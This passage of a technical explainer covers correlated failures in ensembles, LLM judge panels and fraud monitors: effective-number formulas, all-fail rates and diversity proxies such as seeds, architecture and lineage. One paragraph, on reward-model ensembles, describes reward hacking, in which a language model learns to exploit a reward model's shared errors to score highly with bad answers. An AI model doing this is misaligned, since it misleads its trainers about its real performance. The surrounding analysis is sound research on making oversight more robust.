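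The bank can use the corrected figures to decide what to change. The monitors in Pair 2 jointly miss 15 more disguised frauds than difficulty explains, so they probably share a specific weakness, such as a gap in shared training data. Replacing one of them with an unrelated monitor that has the same miss rates should reduce the joint misses from 40 to about 25. The same replacement would not reduce Pair 1's joint misses. To reduce those, the bank needs a monitor that catches more disguised frauds, or one for which different frauds are difficult.

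The preprint *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows how much correcting for question difficulty can matter. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. The preprint compares the correlations between the errors of 72 language models on HELM after adjusting for ability alone and after adjusting for both ability and difficulty. Including difficulty made the correlations much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

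The slightly negative values may come from estimating difficulty with the same models that are being compared, rather than from models complementing each other. The models' deviations from such an estimate must roughly cancel out on each question, so if one model does better than the estimate, others must do worse. With m models, this alone pushes the average correlation towards −1/(m − 1), which is about −0.01 for 72 models but −0.07 for 15.

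More seriously, the correction can hide a weakness that every model shares. Suppose ten monitors built on the same pretrained model all miss one type of fraud, while ninety other monitors all catch it. If the bank estimates difficulty from the ten, these frauds look impossibly hard, and no correlation remains after the correction. If it uses all one hundred, their difficulty is only 10%, and the ten monitors clearly share a blind spot. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* found that its results also changed as more models were added to an initial group from OpenAI. Any report of difficulty-corrected dependence should therefore state which models were used to estimate difficulty.

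Small groups of models also give poor estimates of difficulty. The Colombian law benchmark's developers fitted a similar model to their fifteen language models and warned that its difficulty estimates for individual questions were imprecise. When possible, it is safer to use categories that don't depend on the models' answers, such as the type of fraud or the time a human investigator needed to identify it. Broad categories may mix easy and hard cases, so some of the remaining correlation can still come from difficulty.

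When a panel averages numbers, its models can also share large errors even if their corrected correlation is 0. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a preprint, tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, the rough estimation of unfamiliar quantities. Once the average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors of two answers in the same team had a correlation between −0.01 and 0.03. But different models' average errors on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.6 to 0.7 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Averaging more answers removes the independent scatter but not the shared error. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answer keys changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause of the shared error.

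## Measures for a whole panel

A panel of nine members has 36 pairs and therefore 36 values of φ, but engineers usually want a single figure for the whole panel. The most common is the effective number of members, which is the number of independent members that would carry as much information as the correlated panel.

### The effective number of members

Suppose the bank has k monitors that each miss a share p of frauds. One monitor's column of 0s and 1s has variance v = p(1 − p). For each fraud, the bank can calculate the share of monitors that missed it. If the misses are independent, this share has variance v/k. If they are correlated, every pair also contributes a covariance, which is φ̄v on average, where φ̄ is the mean φ over all pairs. The variance of the share is then:

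variance = (v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

A panel of m independent monitors would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

effective number of members = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

Survey statisticians use the same formula for interviews with people from one neighbourhood, whose answers tend to be alike. They usually credit it to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. If the panel members' failure rates differ, the formula is exact only after rescaling each member's failures to the same variance.

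At a mean φ of 0.4, five monitors are equivalent to 1.92 independent ones, ten to 2.17, and a hundred to 2.46. The effective number never exceeds 2.5, because it approaches 1/φ̄ as k grows. This ceiling is especially low when the panel consists of repeated answers from one model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a preprint, ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most correlated ratings, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

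The effective number shows how far to trust an average of many votes. In the preprint *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues then drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In one category, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant preference in 79% of samples, while a test that treated each answer pair as one observation found one in 52%.

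However, the effective number doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right. On the same 400 answer pairs, Hossain and colleagues compared the five small models, using one prompt each, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The small models had an effective number of 2.77, and their majority vote was right 70.5% of the time. The three frontier models had an effective number of 1.41, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time because each was far more accurate.

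### When some members are more correlated than others

A mean can hide large differences between pairs, so a second version of the effective number uses the correlation matrix, a k-by-k table of every φ with 1s on the diagonal. This version equals k / λ_max, where λ_max is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If each member's failures are scaled to have a variance of 1, λ_max is the greatest variance that any weighted sum of them can have when the squared weights add up to 1.

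Equal weights give a variance of 1 + (k − 1)φ̄, and λ_max is at least that large. The eigenvalue version is therefore never higher than the version based on the mean. The two differ when a few members are much more correlated with the panel than the rest.

Suppose the bank runs six monitors. Three are identical copies, and the other three are independent of the copies and of each other. Three of the fifteen pairs have a φ of 1 and the rest have a φ of 0, so the mean is 0.2 and the effective number is 3. The largest eigenvalue is 3, so the version based on it gives 2. Both figures are lower than the number of different monitors, which is four. The mean-based figure is 3 because a simple average gives half its weight to the copied monitor. If the bank removed the two spare copies, both versions would give 4.

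If no φ is negative, the two versions agree exactly whenever every member has the same average φ with the others. This can happen even if φ varies widely between pairs. For example, a panel of eight monitors, with four copies each of two unrelated models, has an effective number of 2 by either version, although every φ is either 0 or 1.

A third version, the participation ratio, replaces the mean φ in the formula with the mean of φ². The preprint *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) shows that this ratio can rise while the panel's average gets worse. Two pairs of identical members, with no correlation between the pairs, have a participation ratio of 2. Four members that all have a φ of 0.5 with each other have a ratio of 2.29, but the variance of their average is 25% higher.

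### Nine judges worth about two

In May 2026, Guneet Kohli of Apple applied the first two versions to the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel's models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. On the third dataset, AlphaNLI, each judge chose between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. Each dataset contributed 1,000 items, with equal shares of low, medium and high disagreement among the people who labelled them.

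Kohli simulated independent judges to find out what they would have achieved. The simulation was based on how often each actual judge gave a particular answer, such as "contradiction" when the correct answer was "neither", with separate rates for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. For every item, it drew the nine votes independently and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times.

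| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the real panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy of the simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Gap between the simulated and real panels (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

On MNLI, the eigenvalue version gives 2.16, almost the same as 2.18. This shows only that each judge had a similar average φ with the others. Kohli takes it as support for treating the pairs as roughly alike, but φ for individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

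All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items and right on 290. If they erred independently, multiplying their separate rates would give about 0.04 and 29 items. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Some of the 51 failures may be weak evidence about the judges, because on 22 of them fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "correct" label.

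Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Adding judges helped little, since an average set of five already had an effective number of 1.96, and the ceiling at this mean φ is 2.56. Li and colleagues ran 32 judges on the same three datasets and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

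Li and colleagues also estimated how many randomly chosen people would reproduce the full spread of human labels as closely as the 32 judges did. The estimate was between 2.3 and 3.75 people, depending on the dataset. When they instead matched the participation ratio of the judges to that of a group of people, the estimate was between 4.2 and 6.5. An effective number is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which quantity was matched.

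Kohli tried three ways to combine the votes better. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, lowered the MNLI result to 70.7% but closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on a separate test of preference judgements, but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

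### What the difficulty bins can rule out

Items differ in difficulty, and by the Eckhardt–Lee argument this alone makes judges fail together. Kohli's simulation accounts for some of this variation, because each judge is less accurate on items that people disagree about. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the MNLI gap with three bins and 13.5% with ten. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, which removes any other connection between judges, the mean φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

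These results make it unlikely that ambiguity visible to people explains most of the correlation. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67.

But items that are easy for people can be hard for language models, and human disagreement would not reveal this. The average judge was wrong on 32.5% of MNLI items. If the chance of a wrong answer varied between items with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points, the Eckhardt–Lee formula would give a mean φ of 0.39 even if the judges' errors on each item were independent. The bins account for a standard deviation of only about 11 points. The experiment therefore can't show whether the judges share a specific weakness or the same items are simply hard for all of them.

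Measuring difficulty with other models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues adjusted the frontier judges' errors for difficulty as measured by small open-weight models. On one dataset, the mean correlation hardly changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. However, a frontier judge's errors correlated at only 0.07 with an open-weight judge's, so the small models' mistakes contained little information about which items were hard for the frontier judges.

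### Why pairwise figures are not enough

All three versions of the effective number use only pairwise correlations, so they have the limitation Chen proved for panels of three or more members. Chen's example has three members that each fail half the time and are independent in every pair.

Suppose the first two members fail at random, like two coin tosses. In panel A, the third fails exactly when one of the first two fails and the other doesn't. In panel B, it fails exactly when the first two have the same result. Knowing how one member did still gives no information about any other single member, so φ is 0 for every pair and the effective number is 3 in both panels. But the panels behave very differently:

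| | Panel A | Panel B | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No member fails | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Exactly one fails | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Exactly two fail | 75% | 0% | 37.5% |
| All three fail | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| A majority vote fails | 75% | 25% | 50% |

If one flag is enough to block a payment, panel A never misses a fraud and panel B misses a quarter of them. With a majority vote, panel A misses three times as many frauds as panel B.

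Real panels are unlikely to follow such neat rules, but they can have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the mean correlation can fall while majority votes become less reliable.

### The histogram of failures and the all-fail rate

A histogram of the number of failures in each row of the failure table shows how many cases have none, one, two, and so on up to k. For yes-or-no decisions, it gives the failure rate of every rule that depends only on the number of flags. For example, a majority vote of nine fails on the cases with five or more failures.

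Engineers can shuffle each member's column separately and draw a second histogram, which shows what independence would produce. Correlated failures move cases from the middle of the histogram to the two ends. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found this pattern among deployed models, which were all correct or all wrong on more cases than independent models would be. The comparison doesn't test whether some cases are simply harder than others.

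The last bar of the histogram is the all-fail rate, the share of cases on which every member fails. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) divides this rate by the product of the members' failure rates. The all-fail rate is easier to interpret than this ratio, which becomes very large for large panels because each added member shrinks the product. For the nine judges on MNLI, the ratio is about 1,300.

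It also limits what any combination can achieve. A vote, or a router that chooses which model should answer each question, returns an answer that at least one member gave. If every member is wrong, that answer is wrong too. So:

accuracy of the panel ≤ 1 − all-fail rate

gain over the best member ≤ error rate of the best member − all-fail rate

Ludmila Kuncheva had earlier described this limit as the accuracy of an imaginary "oracle" that always picks a correct member when there is one. The limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer or averages numbers, since its result may be one that no member gave.

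On MNLI, at least one of the nine judges was right on 94.9% of items, which is the limit for any method that chooses among their answers. The actual vote was right on 72.0%. Better aggregation could in principle have gained up to 22.9 percentage points, but the methods that Kohli tried couldn't identify which judge was right.

### Chen's measurements across 67 models

Chen measured the all-fail rate on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tasks used only part of the pool:

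| Task | Models | Questions | Questions that every model failed | Best single model | Limit for any selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with open answers (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Multiple-choice science (GPQA-Diamond) | 52 | 130 | 0 | 84.6% | 100% |

The counts are small, as Chen acknowledges. The 95% range is 3.0% to 8.1% for mathematics and 2.6% to 17.6% for programming.

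Chen tested whether pairwise figures could have predicted the mathematics result by fitting a standard statistical model. In it, each language model has a hidden score on every problem and fails when the score is too low. Chen set the correlations between hidden scores to match how often each pair failed together. This predicted an all-fail rate of 2.3%, less than half the measured 5.2%. A simpler version with one correlation for all pairs matched the data for two models but underestimated the all-fail rate for all 67 by a factor of about 2.5.

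A few problems that no model can solve would explain why the error grows with the panel. Suppose 5% of frauds are invisible to every monitor the bank could buy, and each monitor independently misses 10% of the rest. Two monitors would both miss 5.95% of frauds, and ten would all miss 5.0%. Adding monitors can't lower the rate below 5%, but a calculation based on pairwise correlations gives a rate that keeps falling towards zero. Faulty answer keys would produce the same kind of floor. To guard against this in the programming task, Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the tests.

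Chen also warns against using φ as the correlation between the hidden scores, because φ is smaller than that correlation when failures are coded as 0 or 1. In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen made this mistake and concluded that the all-fail rate in mathematics was 32 times higher than predicted.

Some of 52 models will pick the right option by luck, which makes the limit of 100% on the science questions less impressive. Chen removed the options from the same set of questions and had 18 models write their own answers. All 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. A panel of five language models graded the answers by majority vote, and the figure depends heavily on that rule. It would be 3.8% if one judge's approval were enough, and 24.1% if all five had to approve.

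Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best model was right on 92.3% of questions, and the limit for routing was 96.7%. One router recovered about 9% of the difference, with a margin of error that included zero. The other three recovered nothing or did worse than always using the best model.

Adding a member can't raise the all-fail rate, so comparing the rate is fair only between panels of the same size. Even a weak model that guesses will lower it, without improving the panel's decisions.

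### Tasks without a single right answer

All of these measures need someone to decide which answers are failures. For some tasks with several defensible answers, researchers have instead measured how much the answers vary. In the preprint *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models from ten families 15 fictional psychotherapy cases in Spanish. Each model chose from a list of ten therapeutic approaches and wrote an interpretation of 600 to 800 words. Each model ran 30 times on each case, which produced 7,082 usable texts in total.

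An embedding model turned each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists. For every run, Vega-Barbas and colleagues put the similarities between the texts into a matrix and divided its eigenvalues by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. They then calculated the Vendi Score:

effective number of voices = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and 16 if they have nothing in common. The panel averaged 1.69 and never exceeded 1.91, while sixteen texts from a single model scored 1.43. The true difference is probably somewhat larger, because the single model's texts came from runs that listed the ten approaches in different orders, which added variety.

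The 1.69 and the nine judges' 2.18 effective votes are not directly comparable because they come from different formulas and different data. The largest eigenvalue in the psychotherapy study was about 91% of the total, so the eigenvalue version of the effective number would be only about 1.1 for the same texts.

More importantly, 1.69 measures how similar the outputs are, and nobody had marked any of them as a failure. Sixteen interpretations of one case will resemble each other whether they are all good or all bad. Texts about the same patient, in the same format and of about the same length, will also have much in common. Two of them could differ on the one point that matters, such as whether the patient is in danger, and still be close in the embedding.

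A higher score does not always mean more useful variety. Before Vega-Barbas and colleagues removed 78 broken outputs, some of the most "divergent" texts were strings of one repeated character or text in the wrong language. Cases written to allow several interpretations did not produce more varied texts than the others (1.675 effective voices, compared with 1.695 for cases that a shared approach interprets poorly), although no independent therapist had checked that the cases written to allow several interpretations were more open to interpretation.

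Experts can often define failures even when the answers are free text. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a preprint, expert graders assessed seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed on 11 cases, or 34%, with a 95% range of 20% to 52%. In one of these 11 cases, one system recommended a single operation and another recommended surgery in two stages, but both had missed the X-ray finding that decides between these options.

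## Hyperparameters, seeds, architecture and vendor as proxies

Every measure so far requires finished models and cases with known answers, and an engineer who is still planning a panel often has neither. Before the bank trains or buys a second fraud monitor, it knows the monitor's training settings, the pretrained model it would start from, or the company that would supply it. Collecting enough labelled frauds to count joint misses could take months longer. Builders therefore often choose members by how different their origins look. A diversity proxy is any quantity used in this way in place of measured failures. It is useful only if pairs that score as more different also share fewer failures.

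### Hyperparameter distance

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training. They include the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), the dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random) and the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). Hyperparameter distance expresses the differences between two models' settings as a number from 0 to 1.

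Some settings are numbers and others are categories, so a common choice is a measure that the statistician John Gower published in 1971. It compares only the settings that both models have. For a number, the distance is the difference between the two values divided by the range of that setting across all the models in the pool. For a category, it is 0 if the models have the same value and 1 if they don't. The overall distance is the average over the K shared settings:

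distance = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_K) / K

Gower similarity is 1 minus this distance.

Suppose the bank has trained many monitors, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and dropout from 0 to 0.5. Engineers usually change the learning rate by factors rather than by fixed amounts, so a log scale suits it. The full range then covers three tenfold steps. Run 1 has a learning rate of 0.001, dropout of 0.1 and the Adam optimiser. Run 2 has a learning rate of 0.01, dropout of 0.3 and the same optimiser. Their distance is

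(1/3 + 0.2/0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.24.

| Run | Learning rate | Dropout | Optimiser | Distance from run 1 | Distance with an unlogged learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | Adam | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.4 | Adam | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.1 | SGD | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 (run 1 with a new random seed) | 0.001 | 0.1 | Adam | 0 | 0 |

On the log scale, run 2 is further from run 1 than run 3 is, but without the logarithm, run 3 is further. The distance also depends on which other models are in the pool. If the bank adds a monitor with dropout of 0.9, the distance between runs 1 and 3 falls from 0.20 to 0.11, although neither run has changed. Each setting has equal weight, so changing the optimiser counts as much as moving dropout across its entire range, whether or not it affects as many decisions.

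### Models that differ only in their seed

Run 5 has a distance of 0 from run 1, the same as an exact copy of run 1, which would miss all the same frauds. But run 5 might miss different ones, because the random seed determines a network's starting weights and usually the order of its training examples.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained image classifiers several times with the same settings but different starting weights. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the finished networks were about equally accurate but gave different labels to many pictures. Snapshots from a single training run made much more similar predictions, as did networks created by randomly altering the weights of a finished one. The advantage of separate training was larger on harder problems and with more powerful networks.

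Weak networks disagree more often because they make more mistakes, so Fort and colleagues divided disagreement by the error rate. For two networks with equal error rates, this ratio also sets a minimum on the share of failures they have in common. If the ratio is 0.8, each network shares at least 60% of its failures with the other. The share is higher if they sometimes give different wrong answers to the same input. Networks with different seeds can therefore disagree often relative to their error rate and still have most of their failures in common.

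The benefit depends on training each network separately. BatchEnsemble saves compute and memory by having all members share one large table of weights, which each member rescales with its own short lists of numbers. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a preprint, compared four BatchEnsemble members with separately trained networks on images of handwritten digits. The BatchEnsemble members made almost identical predictions, even on distorted and unfamiliar images, while the separately trained networks disagreed substantially. The test was small and used a very simple network, but it shows that members can have different parameters and still behave like one model.

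Seeds and settings can also work together. Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, arranged possible models in a grid, with a different combination of settings in each column and a different seed in each row. An ordinary deep ensemble takes all its members from one column. Their method, called hyper-deep ensembles, could choose from the whole grid:

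1. Train many models with random settings.
2. Pick a few by repeatedly adding the model that most improves the ensemble on validation data, which are cases held back from training.
3. Retrain the chosen settings with several seeds.
4. Repeat the selection on the retrained models.

One method selects ensemble members for their effect on the ensemble's performance. Building an ensemble of four from 100 combinations of settings this way takes at most 116 training runs, compared with 400 for the whole grid. The resulting ensembles outperformed deep ensembles on image classification, so varying the settings seems to add something that new seeds alone do not. But the method never used the distance between members' settings, and some of the gain could also have come from finding better settings.

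### Settings that change few predictions

A distance between settings is informative only if changing those settings changes what the model does. Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek (2025), in *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity*, tested this with six types of model on 21 binary classification datasets. For all but one type, they tried about 500,000 configurations in total. They compared each model with one of the same type with default settings and recorded, for each dataset, the largest share of predictions that changed.

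That share averaged 4% for k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by looking at the most similar known cases. It averaged 14% for decision trees, 20% to 23% for three other model types, and 62% for extreme gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small trees. The same distance can therefore mean very different things for different types of model.

Settings of one model type also varied widely in their effect. In support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, changing gamma altered many predictions and changing degree altered few. Degree has no effect unless the machine uses a polynomial boundary, so two machines with other boundaries could have very different values of degree, and therefore a clearly positive Gower distance, but make identical predictions.

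The 62% for gradient boosting probably comes from a setting that ruined the model, so it is not good evidence that tuning produces very diverse models. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 62% of cases, at least one model is wrong on 31% or more of them. Cavus and colleagues saw this kind of damage directly with elastic net, a regression method. When they raised the strength of its penalty on large coefficients above 1, many more predictions changed and performance fell.

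Performance alone doesn't show how similar two models are, either. Models with the same F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of positive cases caught, sometimes differed greatly in how many of their predictions had changed from the default.

### Comparing hyperparameter distance with loss correlation

Changed predictions include corrected mistakes as well as new ones, so they do not show whether distant models fail on different cases. Purucker, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Q(D)O-ES*, came closer to testing this, because they calculated a settings measure and an error measure for the same ensembles. The settings measure was Gower similarity, averaged over all pairs of members. As far as they knew, nobody had used the similarity of configurations for building ensembles before. They cautioned that different configurations do not guarantee different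 predictions. (The paper's printed formula for numerical settings gives a distance where it should give a similarity, so anyone reusing it needs to subtract the result from 1.)

The error measure was average loss correlation, where a model's loss on a case is 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Correlating two models' losses across all cases shows whether they tend to have high losses on the same ones. This resembles φ, but it uses each model's confidence in the correct answer instead of whether its final answer was wrong.

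Purucker and colleagues compared three ways of choosing an ensemble from a pool of trained models. They used 71 classification datasets with ten splits each. For each split, they used Auto-Sklearn to train models with many algorithms and settings, and kept up to 50. The standard greedy method builds an ensemble by adding one model at a time. A second method, QO-ES, keeps a population of good ensembles and creates new ones by combining and altering them. The third, QDO-ES, does the same but groups ensembles by loss correlation and configuration similarity, and keeps the best one in each group. Diversity guides the search in QDO-ES, but the final choice still depends on validation accuracy.

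QDO-ES, which uses diversity in its search, ranked above QO-ES, which does not, in all four validation comparisons, though not by a statistically significant margin. On test data, it ranked higher in only one of the four. Purucker and colleagues suggest that using diversity in the search increased overfitting, so the search found ensembles that suited the validation data by chance.

All three methods performed similarly. On the credit-g dataset, which has 1,000 cases of credit risk, the best single model had an average ROC AUC of 0.766, where ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The greedy method scored 0.783, QDO-ES 0.785 and QO-ES 0.786, and each method's standard deviation across splits was more than 0.03.

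The experiment doesn't show whether hyperparameter distance predicts shared errors. The paper doesn't report the correlation between the two measures, and QDO-ES always used both together, so its results can't be attributed to either one alone. The same kind of data could easily answer the question, since each pool contains up to 1,225 pairs of models with known settings and losses.

Using different algorithms, a much coarser difference, had a clearer effect. When Purucker and colleagues kept the 50 most accurate models, the average pool contained fewer than three algorithms, compared with about fifteen when they kept the best models from each algorithm family. Their selection procedure chose the more varied pools every time. They scored results on a scale where −1 is the best single model and 0 is the best result on that dataset. On problems with more than two classes, the varied pools raised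 the median ROC AUC score of QDO-ES from −0.39 to −0.16. On two-class problems judged by balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, the median rose only from −0.67 to −0.65. Gower distance gives the choice of algorithm no more weight than any other shared setting, so it may obscure the most important difference between models.

### Architecture and training data

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared several kinds of difference among 82 image classifiers. Earlier studies had found that accurate networks tend to make the same mistakes, but nearly all of those networks had learned from similar labelled images in similar ways. The paper also included newer models, such as CLIP and ALIGN, which had learned by matching images with text.

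They paired each model with a standard network, ResNet-50, and counted the images on which exactly one of the two was right. To keep weak models from looking diverse, they used only models with an accuracy of 74% to 78% for this comparison. The count rose in this order:

1. The same model with new starting weights
2. Different hyperparameters
3. A different architecture
4. A different training objective
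5. Different training data

Because accuracy was almost constant, a higher count means fewer joint failures. For two models that are each wrong on 24% of images, raising the count from 15% to 20% lowers the joint failure rate from 16.5% to 14%, still far above the 5.8% expected if the models failed independently.

An ensemble of ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate) and a version of ALIGN (75.5%) was 83.4% accurate. A version of CLIP did better than ResNet-50 on man-made objects but worse on nature, so in Littlewood and Miller's model, CLIP and ResNet-50 had different difficulty functions. Changing only the architecture produced no such division by subject.

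The order is more useful to a builder than a single distance, but parts of it are uncertain. The training-objective group had only two models. Most pairs with the least overlap differed in both objective and training data, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Every pair also included ResNet-50, and two models that both differ from it may still resemble each other. CLIP and ALIGN, for example, learned in similar ways.

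### Vendor and lineage

Buyers of a commercial language model usually can't see its learning rate or training data. They know its vendor and sometimes its lineage, meaning the pretrained model it was built from.

In the preprint *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of 21 judges at Amazon. The judges read 12,726 product descriptions in four languages and decided whether each supported, contradicted or gave no information about a stated detail, such as the colour silver. Judges from the same "family" had an average error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. The average over all 210 pairs was 0.36, so the panel had an effective number of about 2.6.

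However, each family was a single model with three different prompts. The 0.53 therefore applies to one model answering reworded instructions, and the study has no evidence about two different models from the same vendor. It does show that rewording adds little independence. Seven models with one prompt each and an average correlation of 0.34 would have an effective number of 2.3, and adding the fourteen judges that used reworded prompts raised it only to 2.6.

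Accuracy followed a similar pattern, which also fits the finding by Nogueira and colleagues that changing the model made generated programs more diverse than changing the prompt:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

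These figures depend partly on labels that the judges helped create. A program wrote the product descriptions to fit an intended label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review if a majority of the panel agreed with it. This happened for 89% of the products. An expert checked 400 of these and found 12 wrong labels. Where an accepted label is wrong, the judges' shared mistake counts as a correct answer.

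Evidence on actual vendors is weaker. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that sharing a company raised agreement on wrong answers by only a few points, and the two models that almost always gave the same wrong answer came from different companies. Models from the same vendor may also have different lineages, and models from different vendors may share a lineage.

Lineage has clearer support in work on reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes and get high scores for bad answers, a problem called reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried to prevent this by combining several reward models. In some ensembles, the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the seed used to fine-tune it into a reward model. In others, each member was also pretrained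 separately with a different seed.

Ensembles did better than a single reward model whether their members shared pretraining or were pretrained separately, but the separately pretrained ones generalised better. Shared pretraining therefore seems to give reward models common weaknesses that new fine-tuning seeds do not remove. Even with separate pretraining, some kinds of reward hacking still succeeded because all the reward models made similar errors. Gower distance would be 0 for both kinds of ensemble unless the builder recorded lineage as one of the settings.

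A panel can also include many lineages and still produce similar answers. Vega-Barbas and colleagues had sixteen models from ten families interpret psychotherapy cases, and the panel had fewer than two effective voices. Which model wrote a text affected how far it was from the panel's consensus, but the differences all lay within a narrow range. Vega-Barbas and colleagues conclude that builders can't predict a panel's diversity from its size, its members' properties or their origins, and must measure it on the task. Their single panel is strong evidence that ten families do not guarantee variety, but weaker evidence that origins are useless for comparing panels.

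### When a proxy misleads

Proxies based on settings or origin can fail in at least five ways, most of which engineers can check for:

| Problem | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Inert settings | Models look different but make the same decisions. | Change one setting at a time, and drop any that changes no more decisions than a new seed does. |
| Arbitrary scaling | The order of the pairs depends on the choice of scale, range and weights. | Recalculate the distances with other reasonable scales and see whether the order holds. |
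| Shared training data | Models with different architectures miss the same kinds of case. | Record each model's data sources and test the panel on cases that those sources lack. |
| Hidden common descent | Models from different vendors inherit the same weaknesses. | Ask vendors about lineage, and look for models that often give the same unusual wrong answer. |
| Unequal accuracy | A poor model disagrees often and looks diverse. | Compare models of similar accuracy, or use a measure that corrects for failure rates. |

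Shared training data is the hardest of these to rule out, because vendors often don't disclose their sources. Suppose two vendors train fraud monitors with different architectures on the same archive of old payments. If the archive has no examples of a new type of fraud, both monitors may miss it, and tests on frauds from the archive wouldn't reveal the problem.

### How to validate a proxy

A bank that expects to choose many panels can test whether a proxy works for its own models. It tests a group of finished monitors on the same labelled frauds. For each pair, it calculates the proxy and the corrected φ, which adjusts for unequal miss rates. If hyperparameter distance is a useful proxy, its correlation with the corrected φ should be clearly negative, because more distant pairs should share fewer misses.

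The group should include some monitors that differ only in their seed, to show how much overlap remains when the settings are identical (a distance of 0). If two monitors with the same settings have a corrected φ of 0.5, and monitors with very different settings also average 0.5, varying the settings does not reduce the overlap.

The bank also can't treat every pair of monitors as an independent observation. Ten monitors form 45 pairs, but each monitor belongs to nine of them, so one unusual monitor can affect the whole result. Suppose nine monitors have similar settings and descend from the same pretrained model, and each pair among them has a distance of 0.1 and a corrected φ of 0.6. The tenth has different settings and a different lineage, and its distance from each of the others is 0.5, with a corrected φ of 0.2. Across the 45 pairs, the correlation between distance and corrected φ is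 exactly −1, but it comes entirely from the tenth monitor, which may fail on different frauds because of its lineage rather than its settings.

Bootstrapping the pairs would not expose this. Each bootstrap sample would contain 45 pairs, and only about one sample in 23,000 would include no pair with the tenth monitor. The correlation would be −1 in almost every sample, so the bank would conclude that the correlation was certain.

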